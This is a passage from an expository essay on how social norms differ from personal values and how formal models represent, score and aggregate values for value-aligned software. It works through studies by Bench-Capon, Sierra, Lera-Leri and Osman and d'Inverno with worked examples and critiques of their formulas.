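Norms can also limit how far people act on their values, as Bardi and Schwartz suspected. Testing this requires a separate measure of how strong the norms are.

The psychologist Michele Gelfand and her colleagues call a society tight if it has strong norms and little tolerance for deviant behaviour, and loose if it has weak norms and more tolerance. Wilson and Calanchini (2026) list studies that found differences in tightness among nations, American states, Chinese provinces and 86 nonindustrial societies.

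An invented example shows how tightness could weaken the correlation between a value and behaviour. In a loose town, 70 per cent of the people who care most about nature recycle, compared with 30 per cent of those who care least. If the two groups are the same size, the correlation is 0.40. In a tight town, neighbours complain about anyone who doesn't recycle, so the figures are 97 and 93 per cent, and the correlation falls to 0.09. People in the tight town may care about nature just as much, but their values can explain little of the difference in behaviour because almost everyone recycles.

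Andrey Elster and Gelfand tested this idea in 2021 with data on 38,924 people in 24 nations from the World Values Survey. They found that cultural tightness changed how strongly people's values were related to their behaviour in several areas of life. For example, self-transcendence values were less closely related to civic involvement and environmental behaviour in tighter nations.

This evidence is weaker than the huge number of respondents makes it look, because tightness is a property of nations and only 24 were compared. A simple correlation across 24 cases has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant, so the comparison can detect only fairly large differences. Because the sample of nations is small, a few unusual ones could also affect the result considerably. Another limitation is that respondents reported their own behaviour.

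Tight nations differ from loose ones in other ways. Wilson and Calanchini note that researchers expect tightness to develop in more threatening environments. People who face scarcity or war may have less freedom to act on their values, whatever their neighbours think.

Experiments can avoid some of these problems. In *The Moderating Effect of Cultural Tightness on the Influence of Personal Values* (2026), Elster and Ron activated either personal values or social norms and tested the effect on environmental behaviour. They measured cultural tightness in one study of 762 people and manipulated it in another of 564. In loose settings, activating values changed behaviour, while activating norms had no more effect than the control condition. But another of their hypotheses failed, so the experiments support the account of loose settings better than the theory as a whole. The experiments also covered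 only one kind of behaviour.

### Obligations that need no audience

In the 1970s, before he developed his circle of values, Schwartz proposed the norm-activation model, a theory of how a value can make someone feel obliged to help. Suppose one of the nurse's colleagues goes home ill mid-shift. The nurse notices that patients will suffer if nobody takes over. She believes she could help and is partly responsible for what happens. Because she values the welfare of others, she then feels she ought to stay.

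Each step can fail. She may not realise that anyone needs help, or may assume that the manager will deal with it. Even if she feels obliged to stay, she may look for a reason not to if staying would require too much sacrifice, for instance by deciding that the patients can wait. The model helps explain why people with strong values don't always act on them. A value must come to mind, and under this model the person must also connect it with a particular need and with herself.

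Schwartz called the resulting obligation a personal norm. The name is confusing because nobody else has to share the norm or even know about it. If the nurse ignores a personal norm, she feels guilty or thinks less of herself, whereas if she breaks a social norm, her colleagues may gossip about her or stop covering her shifts. Bicchieri argues that people also feel guilty about breaking a social norm if they accept the expectations behind it, so guilt alone does not distinguish the two.

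A better way to tell a social norm from a personal one is to ask what would change the nurse's mind. If she stays late because of a social norm, she would lose that reason on learning that her colleagues never stay late and don't expect her to. A personal norm would still oblige her to stay, unless she learned that another ward had already sent someone to look after the patients. Her colleagues might still expect her to stay even then.

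Values and social norms can also conflict. Bicchieri describes a country where many people privately condemn corruption but bribery is common and tolerated. Knowing that someone condemns bribery is not enough to predict whether she will pay a bribe.

### What a program could infer

A program with accurate value profiles for everyone in a group could identify rules that members would probably find reasonable, and existing rules that they might be glad to abandon. Formal models attempt the further task of calculating which rule would best serve the members' values. But the profiles would not show which norms the group actually has.

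The Saudi case shows how large the error could be. In the national survey, 82 per cent of the men thought women should be allowed to work outside the home, but only 4 per cent had a wife who did. A program that inferred the norm from the men's opinions would predict wide acceptance of women's work, while one that used only their behaviour might predict that most men opposed it. Both would miss the men's mistaken beliefs about one another. General values, such as equality or tradition, would be an even less direct guide to the norm than these opinions.

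Values also do not determine exactly what a rule requires. Two clinics might care equally about their patients, but one may expect staff to stay until the last patient leaves while the other expects them to hand over promptly at five. *Social Values and Norms* adds that people can satisfy a value to any degree, while a norm sets a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. A program given only a high score for benevolence could not work out how late staff are expected to stay.

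Watching what people do would help, but some norms are hard to observe. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Ik, a starving people in Uganda, mended their roofs at night so that neighbours could not put them in debt by offering help. An observer would see almost no one returning favours, although the norm of returning them was strong enough that people hid their repairs.

To identify a norm in Bicchieri's sense, a program would need people's answers to several questions about a particular situation:

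- What do you do, and what do you think people ought to do?
- What do you think most others do?
- What do you think most others believe you ought to do?
- Would you act differently if you were wrong about them?

The last question matters most, because it separates a social norm from a habit or a personal conviction. People may not know the answer, so an experiment like the one in Riyadh would be more reliable than asking them.

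Developers of language software often blur these distinctions. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 papers on making such software behave in socially desirable ways and found that researchers often did not specify whether values, norms or moral judgements should define what was desirable. A developer who collects people's values and treats them as norms assumes that people know what their neighbours think.

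## Formal models that rank values and score norms

Before a program can work out which option or rule best serves people's values, someone has to write those values down in a form it can calculate with. The simplest candidate is the utility function from economics, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes a person prefers.

### Utility functions

A utility function can represent a person's preferences only if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two outcomes, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she likes a clinic job at least as much as a school job, and the school job at least as much as a hospital job, she also likes the clinic job at least as much as the hospital job. If the number of outcomes is finite, these two conditions are enough. The numbers the function assigns show only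 the order of her preferences, so scoring the three jobs 3, 2 and 1 is equivalent to scoring them 100, 2 and 1.

People who care about several things can easily violate these conditions. Suppose the nurse has a third offer, from a school, and ranks the jobs separately by three of her values.

| Value | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Clinic | School | Hospital |
| Security | School | Hospital | Clinic |
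| Achievement | Hospital | Clinic | School |

If she compares two jobs at a time and picks the one that does better on more values, she prefers the clinic to the school, the school to the hospital and the hospital to the clinic. No scores assigned to the three jobs can represent this cycle. She may also be unable to compare two of the jobs at all, which violates completeness. This differs from indifference, because a slightly higher salary at one job would decide the choice if she were indifferent but might not if she can't compare them.

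The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that economists treat preferences as total comparative evaluations. They are comparative because they rank alternatives, and total because they include everything that influences the choice except the person's beliefs and the limits on what she can do. On this reading, the nurse's preference for the clinic already includes her love of independence, her loan and her dislike of the hospital's manager. A utility function records the result of weighing these things, but not how much each counted.

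Hausman thinks this simplification is sensible for predicting choices but poor for understanding how people deliberate. He also denies that choices alone reveal preferences. In one example he discusses, two men eat at the same pizzeria, one because he likes it best and the other because he wrongly believes his favourite is closed.

Sotala (2016) objects more strongly in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*. He argues that preferences are the wrong thing to learn for hypothetical AI systems that would learn human values and act on them. A preference is a black box that maps situations to choices, so it hides any conflict inside the person. A drug addict, for example, may want a drug and also want not to want it. In an experiment, children pointed at one of two trays and received the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often pointed at the tray with five treats and got two, even though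 they understood the rule. A program that inferred preferences from their choices alone would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

The treats are a problem for inferring preferences from behaviour rather than for utility functions as such, since a function can give five treats a higher number than two. Sotala's best example is about the reasons behind a preference. American law traditionally held that landowners also owned the air above their land, without limit. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala thinks the change probably seemed acceptable because landowners lost little and it made air travel possible. Reaching that judgement requires knowing why people wanted to control their land, and a bare preference for unlimited ownership doesn't include this information.

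A utility function can therefore summarise a person's choices without separating the values behind them. Each of the models below separates those values in a different way.

### Arguments that promote values

In 1995 Phan Minh Dung represented a dispute as a network of arguments, some of which attack others. A person can reasonably accept an argument if she also accepts arguments that defeat all its attackers. Bench-Capon (2003), in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, added to this network the value that each argument promotes and an audience's ranking of those values. He wanted to explain how people can agree about the facts and the logic and still disagree about what to do. For example, two people who value both equality and enterprise may agree that higher taxes would increase equality and reduce enterprise, but disagree about whether to support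 the taxes because they rank the two values differently.

In his model, an attack can fail. Argument X defeats argument Y for a given audience if

1. X attacks Y, and
2. the audience does not rank Y's value above X's.

If both arguments promote the same value, the attack succeeds.

Bench-Capon applies this to a case from the legal theorists Jules Coleman and George Christie. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident. Before he collapses, he enters the house of another diabetic, Carla, while she is out and uses some of her insulin. The questions are whether Hal was justified and whether he owes Carla anything.

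| Argument | Value | Attacks | Life ranks first | Property ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Hal may use Carla's insulin to save his life | Life | None | Accepted | Accepted |
| B. It is wrong to infringe another person's property rights | Property | A | Accepted | Rejected |
| C. If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights | Property | B | Rejected | Accepted |
| D. Nobody should die for being poor, so Hal need not pay | Life | C | Accepted | Accepted |

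The analysis of the table starts with D, which nothing attacks. For an audience that ranks life above property, D is accepted and defeats C. With C defeated, no remaining argument attacks B, so B is accepted too. But B's attack on A fails because A promotes the higher value. This audience concludes that Hal may take the insulin and owes Carla nothing.

If property ranks above life, D still stands, but its attack on C fails. C then defeats B, since both promote property and neither outranks the other. With B defeated, A has no remaining attacker. This audience also lets Hal take the insulin, but requires him to pay for it.

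Both audiences accept A, though for different reasons. Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience must accept it, however that audience ranks the values. Such arguments are useful in a dispute because people can agree on them without first agreeing about their values. In Dung's original network, which has no values, D would defeat C, so B would survive and defeat A. D, which was meant to help a poor man in Hal's position, would thus make it wrong for him to take the insulin at all.

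Bench-Capon treats fact as a special value that every audience must rank highest. Otherwise people could dismiss inconvenient evidence by saying that they care more about something else. For example, someone might object that Hal put Carla's own life at risk. This objection also promotes life, so it defeats A for the audience that ranks life first. The reply that Carla had plenty of insulin is a factual one, so it defeats the objection for every audience.

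The model assumes that the two sides already agree on which arguments exist, which attack which, and what value each one promotes. Each argument can promote only one value. The ranking also leaves out how much of each value is at stake, so for an audience that puts life first, the loss of someone's house could never outweigh even a tiny risk to life. In Schwartz's account, by contrast, people trade values off according to how relevant each is to the situation. Checking whether every audience would accept an argument can take a long time, because ten values have 3,628,800 possible rankings, though Bench-Capon expects most disputes to involve only a few values, often just two.

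This model captures one of the three roles that social scientists give values, which is guiding choice. It does so better than a utility function because it shows which priority led to which verdict. But it doesn't establish that the person held the priority before reaching the verdict. Someone who would rather not pay Carla can say that he puts life above property, which is the kind of after-the-fact justification that Kristiansen and Zanna described.

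### Scoring a norm

A norm affects many people over time, so evaluating it takes more than one judgment. In *Value alignment*, Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to calculate how well a norm serves a value. They represent the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. They model a value as a graded preference between states, which measures how much better or worse a person considers the second state than the first, judged by that value alone. The preference ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means the two states are equally good.

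A norm changes where actions lead. For instance, if a country introduces a 20 per cent income tax, receiving a salary leads to a state in which the person has less money than before the tax existed. Sierra and colleagues consider all the paths, or sequences of steps, that are possible under the norm, and define

alignment = sum of the preferences for every step on every path ÷ total number of steps

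A positive score means that the norm tends to lead to states that are better by that value, and a negative score means that it tends to lead to worse ones. The score is specific to a particular person because it depends on that person's preferences.

Sierra and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, they earn 6 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 9 and the other nothing. If both defect, they earn 3 each. One possible norm is no tax. Another is a graduated tax on each round's earnings, which takes nothing from 3, takes 3 from 6 and takes 5 from 9. The value is equality, and one of their formulas for it is

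inequality = gap between the players' totals ÷ the larger total

preference for a step = inequality before − inequality after

For example, in a two-round game where Alice always cooperates and Bob can choose whether to cooperate in each round, there are four possible paths. Both players start with nothing, which counts here as perfect equality.

| What Bob does | Totals without tax (Alice, Bob) | Final inequality | Totals with tax (Alice, Bob) | Final inequality |
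|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates twice | 12, 12 | 0 | 6, 6 | 0 |
| Cooperates, then defects | 6, 15 | 0.60 | 3, 7 | 0.57 |
| Defects, then cooperates | 6, 15 | 0.60 | 3, 7 | 0.57 |
| Defects twice | 0, 18 | 1 | 0, 8 | 1 |

On the second path without tax, the first round leaves both players with 6, so inequality stays at 0 and the preference for that step is 0. The second round raises inequality to 0.60, a preference of −0.60. On the third path, the first round raises inequality from 0 to 1, a preference of −1, and the second lowers it to 0.60, a preference of +0.40. These also sum to −0.60. The preferences across all four paths sum to −2.20, and dividing by the eight steps gives an alignment of −0.275. With the tax, the same calculation gives −0.268.

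The tax is therefore slightly better aligned with equality, by 0.007. A flat tax of one third would score the same as no tax, because it reduces both totals by the same proportion. Sierra and colleagues obtained the same order of the three norms when they simulated ten rounds. A ten-round game can have over a million paths, so they averaged over a random sample.

The example also reveals a weakness in the score. With this formula, the preferences along a path always add up to the inequality at the start minus the inequality at the end, so changes in between have no effect. A society that was grossly unequal for nine years and equal in the tenth would score as well as one that was equal throughout. Sierra and colleagues suggest that future versions could account for such fluctuations or give some states more weight than others.

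The tax money also disappears. When both players cooperate twice, the tax halves what each has without changing the score, because they remain equal. Other values could reflect the loss, but only if someone included them.

A more serious problem is that the formula counts every path equally. One of the main reasons to tax defectors is that people might then defect less often, but a norm's score can't reflect this because the formula treats defecting as just as likely as before. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that real choices are not equally probable, and say one could weight the paths if their probabilities were known. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, Osman and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to how norms work by describing them as rewards and punishments that make some outcomes more probable.

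The method of averaging can also change a norm's score, even when people's values stay the same. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) uses almost the same definition as Sierra and colleagues, but averages within each path before averaging across paths. Suppose a norm allows one path with a single step worth +0.6, and another with three steps worth −0.2 each. Sierra and colleagues' formula gives 0, a neutral score, because the four steps cancel out. The other formula averages 0.6 and −0.2 and gives +0.2, a fairly good score.

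It is also unclear when a preference counts as being about equality. Sierra and colleagues offer four formulas that a person might use for this value, and one of them rewards the person's own gain regardless of what anyone else has, which most people would call self-interest. The mathematics works equally well with any formula, so it doesn't show whether a formula has anything to do with the value it is named after. Grounding a value, which means tying it to a condition that a program can check, is a separate task.

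The score gives a person grounds for accepting or rejecting a norm, which is the role Williams and Albert assign to values. But the model leaves out the expectations that, according to Bicchieri, make people follow a norm. A norm against women working would probably have scored low on the values of most men in the Riyadh study, yet their mistaken beliefs about one another helped keep it in place.

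### Combining the values of a group

People who live under the same norm may rank their values differently, so a group score requires combining their rankings. Sierra and colleagues note that the result can depend on the order in which one does this. Suppose Eva and Tom are judging a plan to put cameras in their building.

| | Security | Privacy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | +0.8 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
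| Tom | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Lower of the two | −0.4 | −0.6 | |

Suppose we average across values but take the lower score across people, to protect the less satisfied person. If we average first, both people are mildly in favour and the plan scores +0.1. If we first take the lower score on each value and then average, the plan scores −0.5. Averaging at both stages would give the same score in either order, but would give the less satisfied person no special protection.

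*Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) represents the choice between total agreement and protection for the worst-off as a single adjustable number. In the model, a value system has two parts. The first records how strongly a person thinks that doing or not doing each action promotes or demotes each value, from −1 to 1. This allows people to share a value but apply it differently. For example, mourners may show respect by wearing black in one culture and white in another. The second part records how strongly the person prefers each value to every other value, from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for indifference.

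The group's consensus is the set of numbers closest to everyone's own. For a single number c, this means choosing c to minimise

(w₁|r₁ − c|ᵖ + w₂|r₂ − c|ᵖ + … + wₙ|rₙ − c|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here r is each member's number, w is the weight that member gets, and p determines how much large disagreements count. At p = 1, the consensus minimises the total disagreement, which Lera-Leri and colleagues call the utilitarian solution. At p = 2, the consensus is the ordinary weighted average. As p grows towards infinity, only the largest disagreement matters, so the consensus makes that disagreement as small as possible, which they call the egalitarian solution.

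They tried the method on 34 countries in the European Values Study, a large survey, using two values, religiosity and permissiveness. They measured a country's preference for religiosity as the share of its people who consider religion important in their lives. That share ranged from 0.22 in Czechia to 0.94 in Georgia.

| Aim | Countries count equally | Countries count by population |
|---|---|---|
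| Least total disagreement (p = 1) | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| Least disagreement for the worst-off (p = ∞) | 0.580 | 0.580 |

The first figure in the top row is essentially a median. The two middle countries are Lithuania, at 0.48, and Russia, at 0.51. Any number between them gives the same total disagreement, because moving it within that range brings it closer to 17 countries and takes it farther from the other 17 by the same amount. Large countries such as Germany, France and Britain lean toward permissiveness, so weighting by population lowers the figure below 0.5 and ranks permissiveness first.

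The 0.580 in the bottom row is the midpoint between Czechia's and Georgia's answers. Neither the populations nor the other 32 countries' answers affect it. If Georgia had reported 1.00 instead of 0.94, the consensus would have moved to 0.61, whereas at p = 1 it would not have changed. A rule that protects the worst-off in this way therefore gives people a reason to exaggerate, and whoever holds the most extreme view gains the most from doing so.

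These differences also affect judgements about actions. When countries are weighted by population, permissiveness favours adoption by same-sex couples in the p = 1 consensus (0.187) but weighs slightly against it in the p = ∞ consensus (−0.077). Both results come from the same survey answers, so choosing between them is a decision about fairness that the survey data cannot settle. Lera-Leri and colleagues present the study only as an illustration. This caution is justified because someone who doesn't consider religion important may not value permissiveness either. A later paper, *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, also estimates people's individual value systems before combining them.

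A single consensus may suit nobody. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) describes four friends deciding whether to travel in a private car or share one. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rate the private car's safety at 7, 3, 3 and 1. The average is 3.5, which is far from the first and last friends' ratings.

Their solution is to let several groups form, each with its own agreement. Every member states how far he or she is willing to move. People whose value systems are similar enough become linked and gradually adjust towards one another, and a link breaks if staying in it would take someone past that limit. Moving costs more on the values a person cares about most:

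cost = ((group's rating − own rating) ÷ (1 − weight of the value))²

The second and third friends both rate the car's safety at 3, but the second gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the third 0.3. If the group settled on a rating of 4, the penalty would be 6.25 for the second friend and about 2.04 for the third.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that, in two case studies based on real surveys, people end up much better off by this measure with separate group agreements than with a single consensus. This result is almost guaranteed, because a small group of similar people can always find an agreement closer to its members than one that has to include everybody. The drawback is that some decisions, such as a country's tax law, apply to everyone, so somebody would still have to combine the groups' agreements.

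Of these models, this one comes closest to the idea that shared values draw people together. But it assumes the idea as a rule, so it can't provide evidence for it. It also uses actual similarity, which had almost no effect on liking in Tidwell and colleagues' speed dates. The rule makes more sense as a claim about who can reach a joint decision, which is all the model needs, than about who will become friends.

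### Representing a value and satisfying it

A program could contain any of these models and still behave badly. Steels (2024), in *Values, Norms and AI*, distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. A system is value-aware if it has an explicit, formal representation of values, and value-aligned if the outcomes it produces reflect those values. Steels applies the same distinction to norms, with the example of a driver who is aware of a norm but not aligned with it because she knows she must stop at a red light but drives through it when she is in a hurry and sees no cars coming.

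Software can also serve a value without representing it. A clinic's booking program, for example, may serve patients' welfare very well by always offering the next appointment to the most urgent case. But it could not explain its decisions in terms of that value. Steels considers such explanations a major advantage of explicit representation. With them, someone blocked by a social media platform could find out which rule he broke and which value the rule protects.

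Bench-Capon's framework makes a program value-aware by including the values and their ranking, but it does not ensure that anyone acts on the verdict. The score that Sierra and colleagues calculate measures alignment only as well as its formula represents the value. Lera-Leri and colleagues compute a consensus that represents a group's values, but a program could represent that consensus perfectly and still produce outcomes that most of the members dislike.

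Steels warns that formal models could increase technocratic control. Legislators leave laws partly ambiguous on purpose, so that courts can apply them flexibly and adapt them as society changes. Values can also outlive the conditions that justified them. Montes and colleagues would have programs choose norms for themselves, using goals that people have set to express each value. They want these goals to persist so that people, rather than the programs, control what the values mean. But a persistent goal stays in force after the people who set it change their minds, unless someone updates it.

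## A formal model that ties values to measurable conditions

Sierra and colleagues' score leaves whoever writes the formula to tie each value to a checkable condition, a task called grounding. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) focuses on that task. It explicitly bases its model on social psychology and illustrates it with a real app.

The app, uHelp, helps people find someone they know who can do them a favour, such as covering a shift or lending chairs for a party. When the app's developers met potential users, they found that fairness was an important value. A group of single parents in Barcelona wanted to prevent greedy members from always asking for help and never offering it. To them, fairness meant balanced give and take. This didn't suit a second group, whose volunteers help older people, because the older people should feel free to ask without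 giving anything back. For this group, fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

### Labels and checkable properties

Osman and d'Inverno represent a value as a graph, which they call a value taxonomy. It has three parts:

1. Nodes, which are either labels, such as "fairness", or properties, which are conditions a program can check.
2. Arrows that lead from more general nodes to more specific ones.
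3. An importance function, which gives each node a number or leaves it undefined. In their examples the numbers run from −1 (opposed) through 0 (indifferent) to 1 (most important).

The taxonomy for fairness in uHelp looks like this:

- Fairness
  - Reciprocity
    - Balanced give and take
      - Property p₁: a member's requests are in proportion to her offers of help
      - Property p₂: her requests are in proportion to the times others chose her to help
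  - Fair treatment
    - Balanced division of labour
      - Property p₃: volunteers do equal numbers of tasks
    - Fair reward (no property yet)

The arrows never form a loop, but a node can have several parents. For example, equal treatment is a more specific form of both equality and social justice. Properties can appear only at the ends of branches.

Osman and d'Inverno imagine how a group might come to need both p₁ and p₂. If the app used only p₂, someone who kept offering help but was never chosen would lose the right to ask for help herself. Adding p₁ gives her credit for her offers.

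A program can evaluate behaviour using only the properties. The labels let people discuss what fairness should mean in their group, but a label without a property has no effect on the final score. For example, fair reward should reflect how hard each task is, and the program does not account for difficulty until someone writes a property for it.

### Why a parent's importance is an average

The model requires a parent's importance to be consistent with its children's. Osman and d'Inverno want any rule for combining the children's numbers to have three properties:

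1. Symmetry: the order of the children makes no difference.
2. Idempotence: if all the children have the same importance, the parent has it too.
3. Monotonicity: raising a child's importance never lowers the parent's.

The last two keep the parent between its least and most important children. Suppose that three children have importances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If we lowered them all to 0.2, the parent would be at 0.2 by idempotence. By monotonicity, lowering the children cannot have raised the parent, so it must have started at 0.2 or above. Raising all three to 0.8 shows in the same way that it started at 0.8 or below. Rules with all three properties belong to a family called averaging operators, from which Osman and d'Inverno choose the simplest:

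parent's importance = sum of the children's importances ÷ number of children

The three properties don't require the simple average, since the median and even the maximum also satisfy them. With the average, adding a minor child can lower the importance of its parent, which is a serious drawback in a model whose taxonomies should grow with experience. Suppose that fairness has one child, reciprocity, with an importance of 0.8, so fairness is at 0.8 too. The group then adds fair treatment as a minor part of fairness, with an importance of 0.2. Fairness drops to 0.5, although nobody has come to care less about it. Monotonicity doesn't prevent this because it only covers changes to existing children. With the maximum, fairness would have stayed at 0.8.

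People seldom give a number for every node, so *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024), a longer account of the model, provides an algorithm that fills the gaps. If a parent is at 0.6 and one of its two children is at 0.9, the other must be at 0.3. But if the parent is at 0.9 and one child is at 0.2, the same calculation puts the other at 1.6, above the top of the scale. The published algorithm halts if the numbers people supply contradict one another, but it does not check whether the numbers it calculates exceed the scale.

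### Weights that depend on context

Each group keeps the general taxonomy but decides how important each item in it is. The numbers below are Osman and d'Inverno's illustrations, not survey results. In their example, the single parents see the other group's idea of fairness and decide to include it alongside their own.

| Property | Volunteers who help older people | Single parents, after revising |
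|---|---|---|
| p₁: requests in proportion to offers | 0 | 0.8 |
| p₂: requests in proportion to times chosen | 0 | 0 |
| p₃: tasks spread evenly | 0.9 | 0.7 |

An importance of 0 means that a property is irrelevant to the group. For the volunteers, Osman and d'Inverno say that every label above p₃ inherits its importance of 0.9, which is true only if the program leaves out the zeros before averaging. If it includes them, reciprocity gets 0, fair treatment gets 0.9, and fairness gets 0.45. The algorithms in the longer account average first and remove irrelevant branches afterwards, so they would give fairness 0.45. The volunteers would then appear only moderately interested in fairness because one meaning of the word doesn't apply to them.

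### Scoring a group's behaviour

To score how well a group's behaviour aligns with a value, Osman and d'Inverno combine each property's importance with the degree to which the group satisfies it:

alignment = sum of (importance × satisfaction) ÷ number of properties

In their example, a group's incentives to volunteer work only moderately well, so it satisfies p₁ to a degree of 0.5. Its rules spread tasks quite evenly, so it satisfies p₃ to a degree of 0.9. If p₁ has an importance of 1 and p₃ has 0.5, the score is

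(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.475

They describe this as a weighted average, but a weighted average normally divides by the sum of the weights, which would give 0.95 ÷ 1.5, or 0.633. With the published formula, a group that satisfied both properties completely would score only 0.75. If it gave each property an importance of 0.2, it would score 0.2.

The published score therefore mixes how fairly a group behaves with how much it cares about fairness, so a low score could mean either that the group is unfair or that it cares little about fairness. Dividing by the sum of the weights avoids this problem, at least if no weight is negative. One could still defend the published score on the grounds that serving a value achieves less when the group considers that value minor.

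The score from the published formula also depends on whether the program counts irrelevant properties. By definition, a group's taxonomy contains every node of the general one, including p₂. If p₂ has zero importance, the sum is still 0.95, but dividing it by three properties gives 0.317. The example divides by two because it uses a version of the taxonomy that hides p₂. This raises the score by half, although Osman and d'Inverno describe hiding such branches as an optional step that makes the graph easier to read.

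### A formula that rewards the wrong person

In words, Osman and d'Inverno say that fairness in a mutual-aid group can mean not asking for more help than one volunteers. They then define p₁ as

requests ÷ offers > 1

This is true of people who ask for more than they offer. The formula for the degree of satisfaction has the same problem. If R is requests divided by offers, satisfaction is (R − 1) ÷ (maximum R − 1) when R is above 1, and R − 1 otherwise. With a maximum R of 5, three invented members would score as follows.

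| Member | Requests | Offers | R | Satisfaction of p₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly asks | 8 | 2 | 4 | +0.75 |
| Does both equally | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Mostly helps | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | −0.75 |

The member whom the single parents wanted to guard against gets the best score. If a member never offers help, the program divides by zero. Software that tried to raise the score would encourage members to ask for more help and offer less.

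The intended direction is clear, because the same paper elsewhere uses offers exceeding requests as an example of a property. But p₂ and the longer account have the same reversal. Osman and d'Inverno posted a revision of the original paper in February 2026 with the formulas unchanged.

The reversal would be easy to fix, so it doesn't refute the model, but it does show how such errors can go unnoticed. The worked example assumes a satisfaction of 0.5 for p₁ and never calculates it from anyone's requests and offers, so it could not expose the mistake. Osman and d'Inverno also expect users to agree on the labels and engineers to write the properties. The single parents would probably have objected at once to a score of +0.75 for a member who mostly asks, but they would have had no reason to object to the word "reciprocity". It would be safer to show users how a formula scores a few invented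 people before anyone relies on it.

Even if the inverted fraction were corrected, someone would have to decide what balance means. "No more than one offers" limits only how much a person asks for, so someone who only helps others meets it, though under "balanced give and take" she would seem to be giving too much. The worked example raises another difficulty by applying p₁ to a whole group. A group's total requests can equal its total offers even if half the members do all the asking and the other half do all the offering.

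The formula for p₃ is at least a reasonable start, since it compares the actual spread of tasks with a perfectly even one. But it counts lending some chairs and covering a shift as one task each, ignoring how much work each takes.

### How closely the model follows psychology

In the longer account, Osman and d'Inverno compare their model in detail with the work of Rohan and Schwartz, and some of the parallels are good. Rohan wanted researchers to keep value the noun separate from value the verb, and the model does this by storing importances in the taxonomy and evaluating behaviour with a separate score. It also has a notation for what one person or group believes another's values are, which is useful because both liking and norms can depend on mistaken beliefs about other people.

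Osman and d'Inverno also point out that Schwartz calculates the importance of a basic value by averaging the questionnaire items that belong to it. But he does so for a different reason. These items are several attempts to measure the same thing, so a low rating on one is some evidence that the person cares less about the value. In the taxonomy, a value's children are different things that the value can mean, so if the volunteers consider reciprocity irrelevant to their work, this is no evidence that they care less about fairness.

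The model also leaves out the central idea of Schwartz's circle, that some values support each other and others conflict. Osman and d'Inverno say that their taxonomies cover the relations between values, but the arrows show only which concept is more general. A taxonomy could group Schwartz's ten values under his four broad headings, but it could not show that achievement conflicts with benevolence.

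In their model, Osman and d'Inverno openly depart from one of the five features that Schwartz and Bilsky listed, that values reach beyond specific situations. They argue that values depend on context and change over time, citing their work with firefighters, whose values they found to be quite different in Costa Rica and Catalonia. But Schwartz already accepts that groups rank values differently. The two uHelp groups also consist of different people, so their disagreement doesn't show that anyone's values change from one situation to another.

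Schwartz can explain such cases without giving up the feature, because he holds that a value's importance to a person is fairly stable while its relevance varies with the situation. Osman and d'Inverno use one number for both. A volunteer may care a great deal about reciprocity among her friends but think it has no place in helping older people. The model gives reciprocity a 0 in that setting, the same score it would give for someone who doesn't care about reciprocity anywhere. Osman and d'Inverno also make a value's importance in a particular context independent of its general importance. A person's general priorities would then not help predict what she does next, and such prediction is the main reason to measure them.

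The departure is easier to accept if the grounding is all that changes. Both groups value fairness but differ over what it requires of their members. A rule that members must not ask for more than they offer is closer to what Williams and Albert call a norm than to a value. The model could reflect this distinction by keeping a stable importance for each label and adding a separate number for how relevant each property is in a given context.

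### Four principles in a hospital

Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues have taken the approach to Hospital del Mar in Barcelona. In *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field*, they explain that they aim to help medical staff decide when to follow or break a protocol, and hospital boards decide when to update one. They use four established principles of medical ethics: beneficence (doing the patient good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice.

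In *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues describe several months of discussions with three of the hospital's doctors in 2023 and 2024. They report that the discussions produced clear equations for beneficence and non-maleficence, which compare a patient's condition before and after treatment on variables such as pain and frailty. They still hoped a larger study would show exactly how much each change should count.

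In the simplest version, the program subtracts each "after" number from its "before" number and adds up the results, so a fall counts as an improvement. This is right for pain but wrong for the ability to wash and eat without help, where higher numbers are better, unless someone reverses that scale first. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues note that each scale needs to be designed with this in mind, and it would be easy to repeat the mistake in p₁ here.

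For autonomy, they identified three norms. Staff must tell a patient what will happen with and without a treatment, unless the patient prefers not to know. Staff must also respect the patient's wishes, and must not pressure anyone to accept or refuse treatment. The medical team decides whether staff followed each norm and enters 1 or 0. The program therefore combines human judgements and doesn't check the conditions itself.

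Justice was the only one of the four principles for which Osman and d'Inverno found no clear norms. But when they asked three doctors at the hospital to rank the principles, all three put justice first.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues concluded that such discussions took too long and captured only three people's views. They planned to ask many doctors and nurses to judge invented patient cases, then search for the formulas that best fit the answers. *Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2025) outlines an algorithm that learns from such judgements. It scores the possible treatments on each principle and keeps the Pareto-optimal ones, those for which no alternative scores at least as well on every principle and better on at least one.

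| Treatment (invented scores) | Beneficence | Non-maleficence | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
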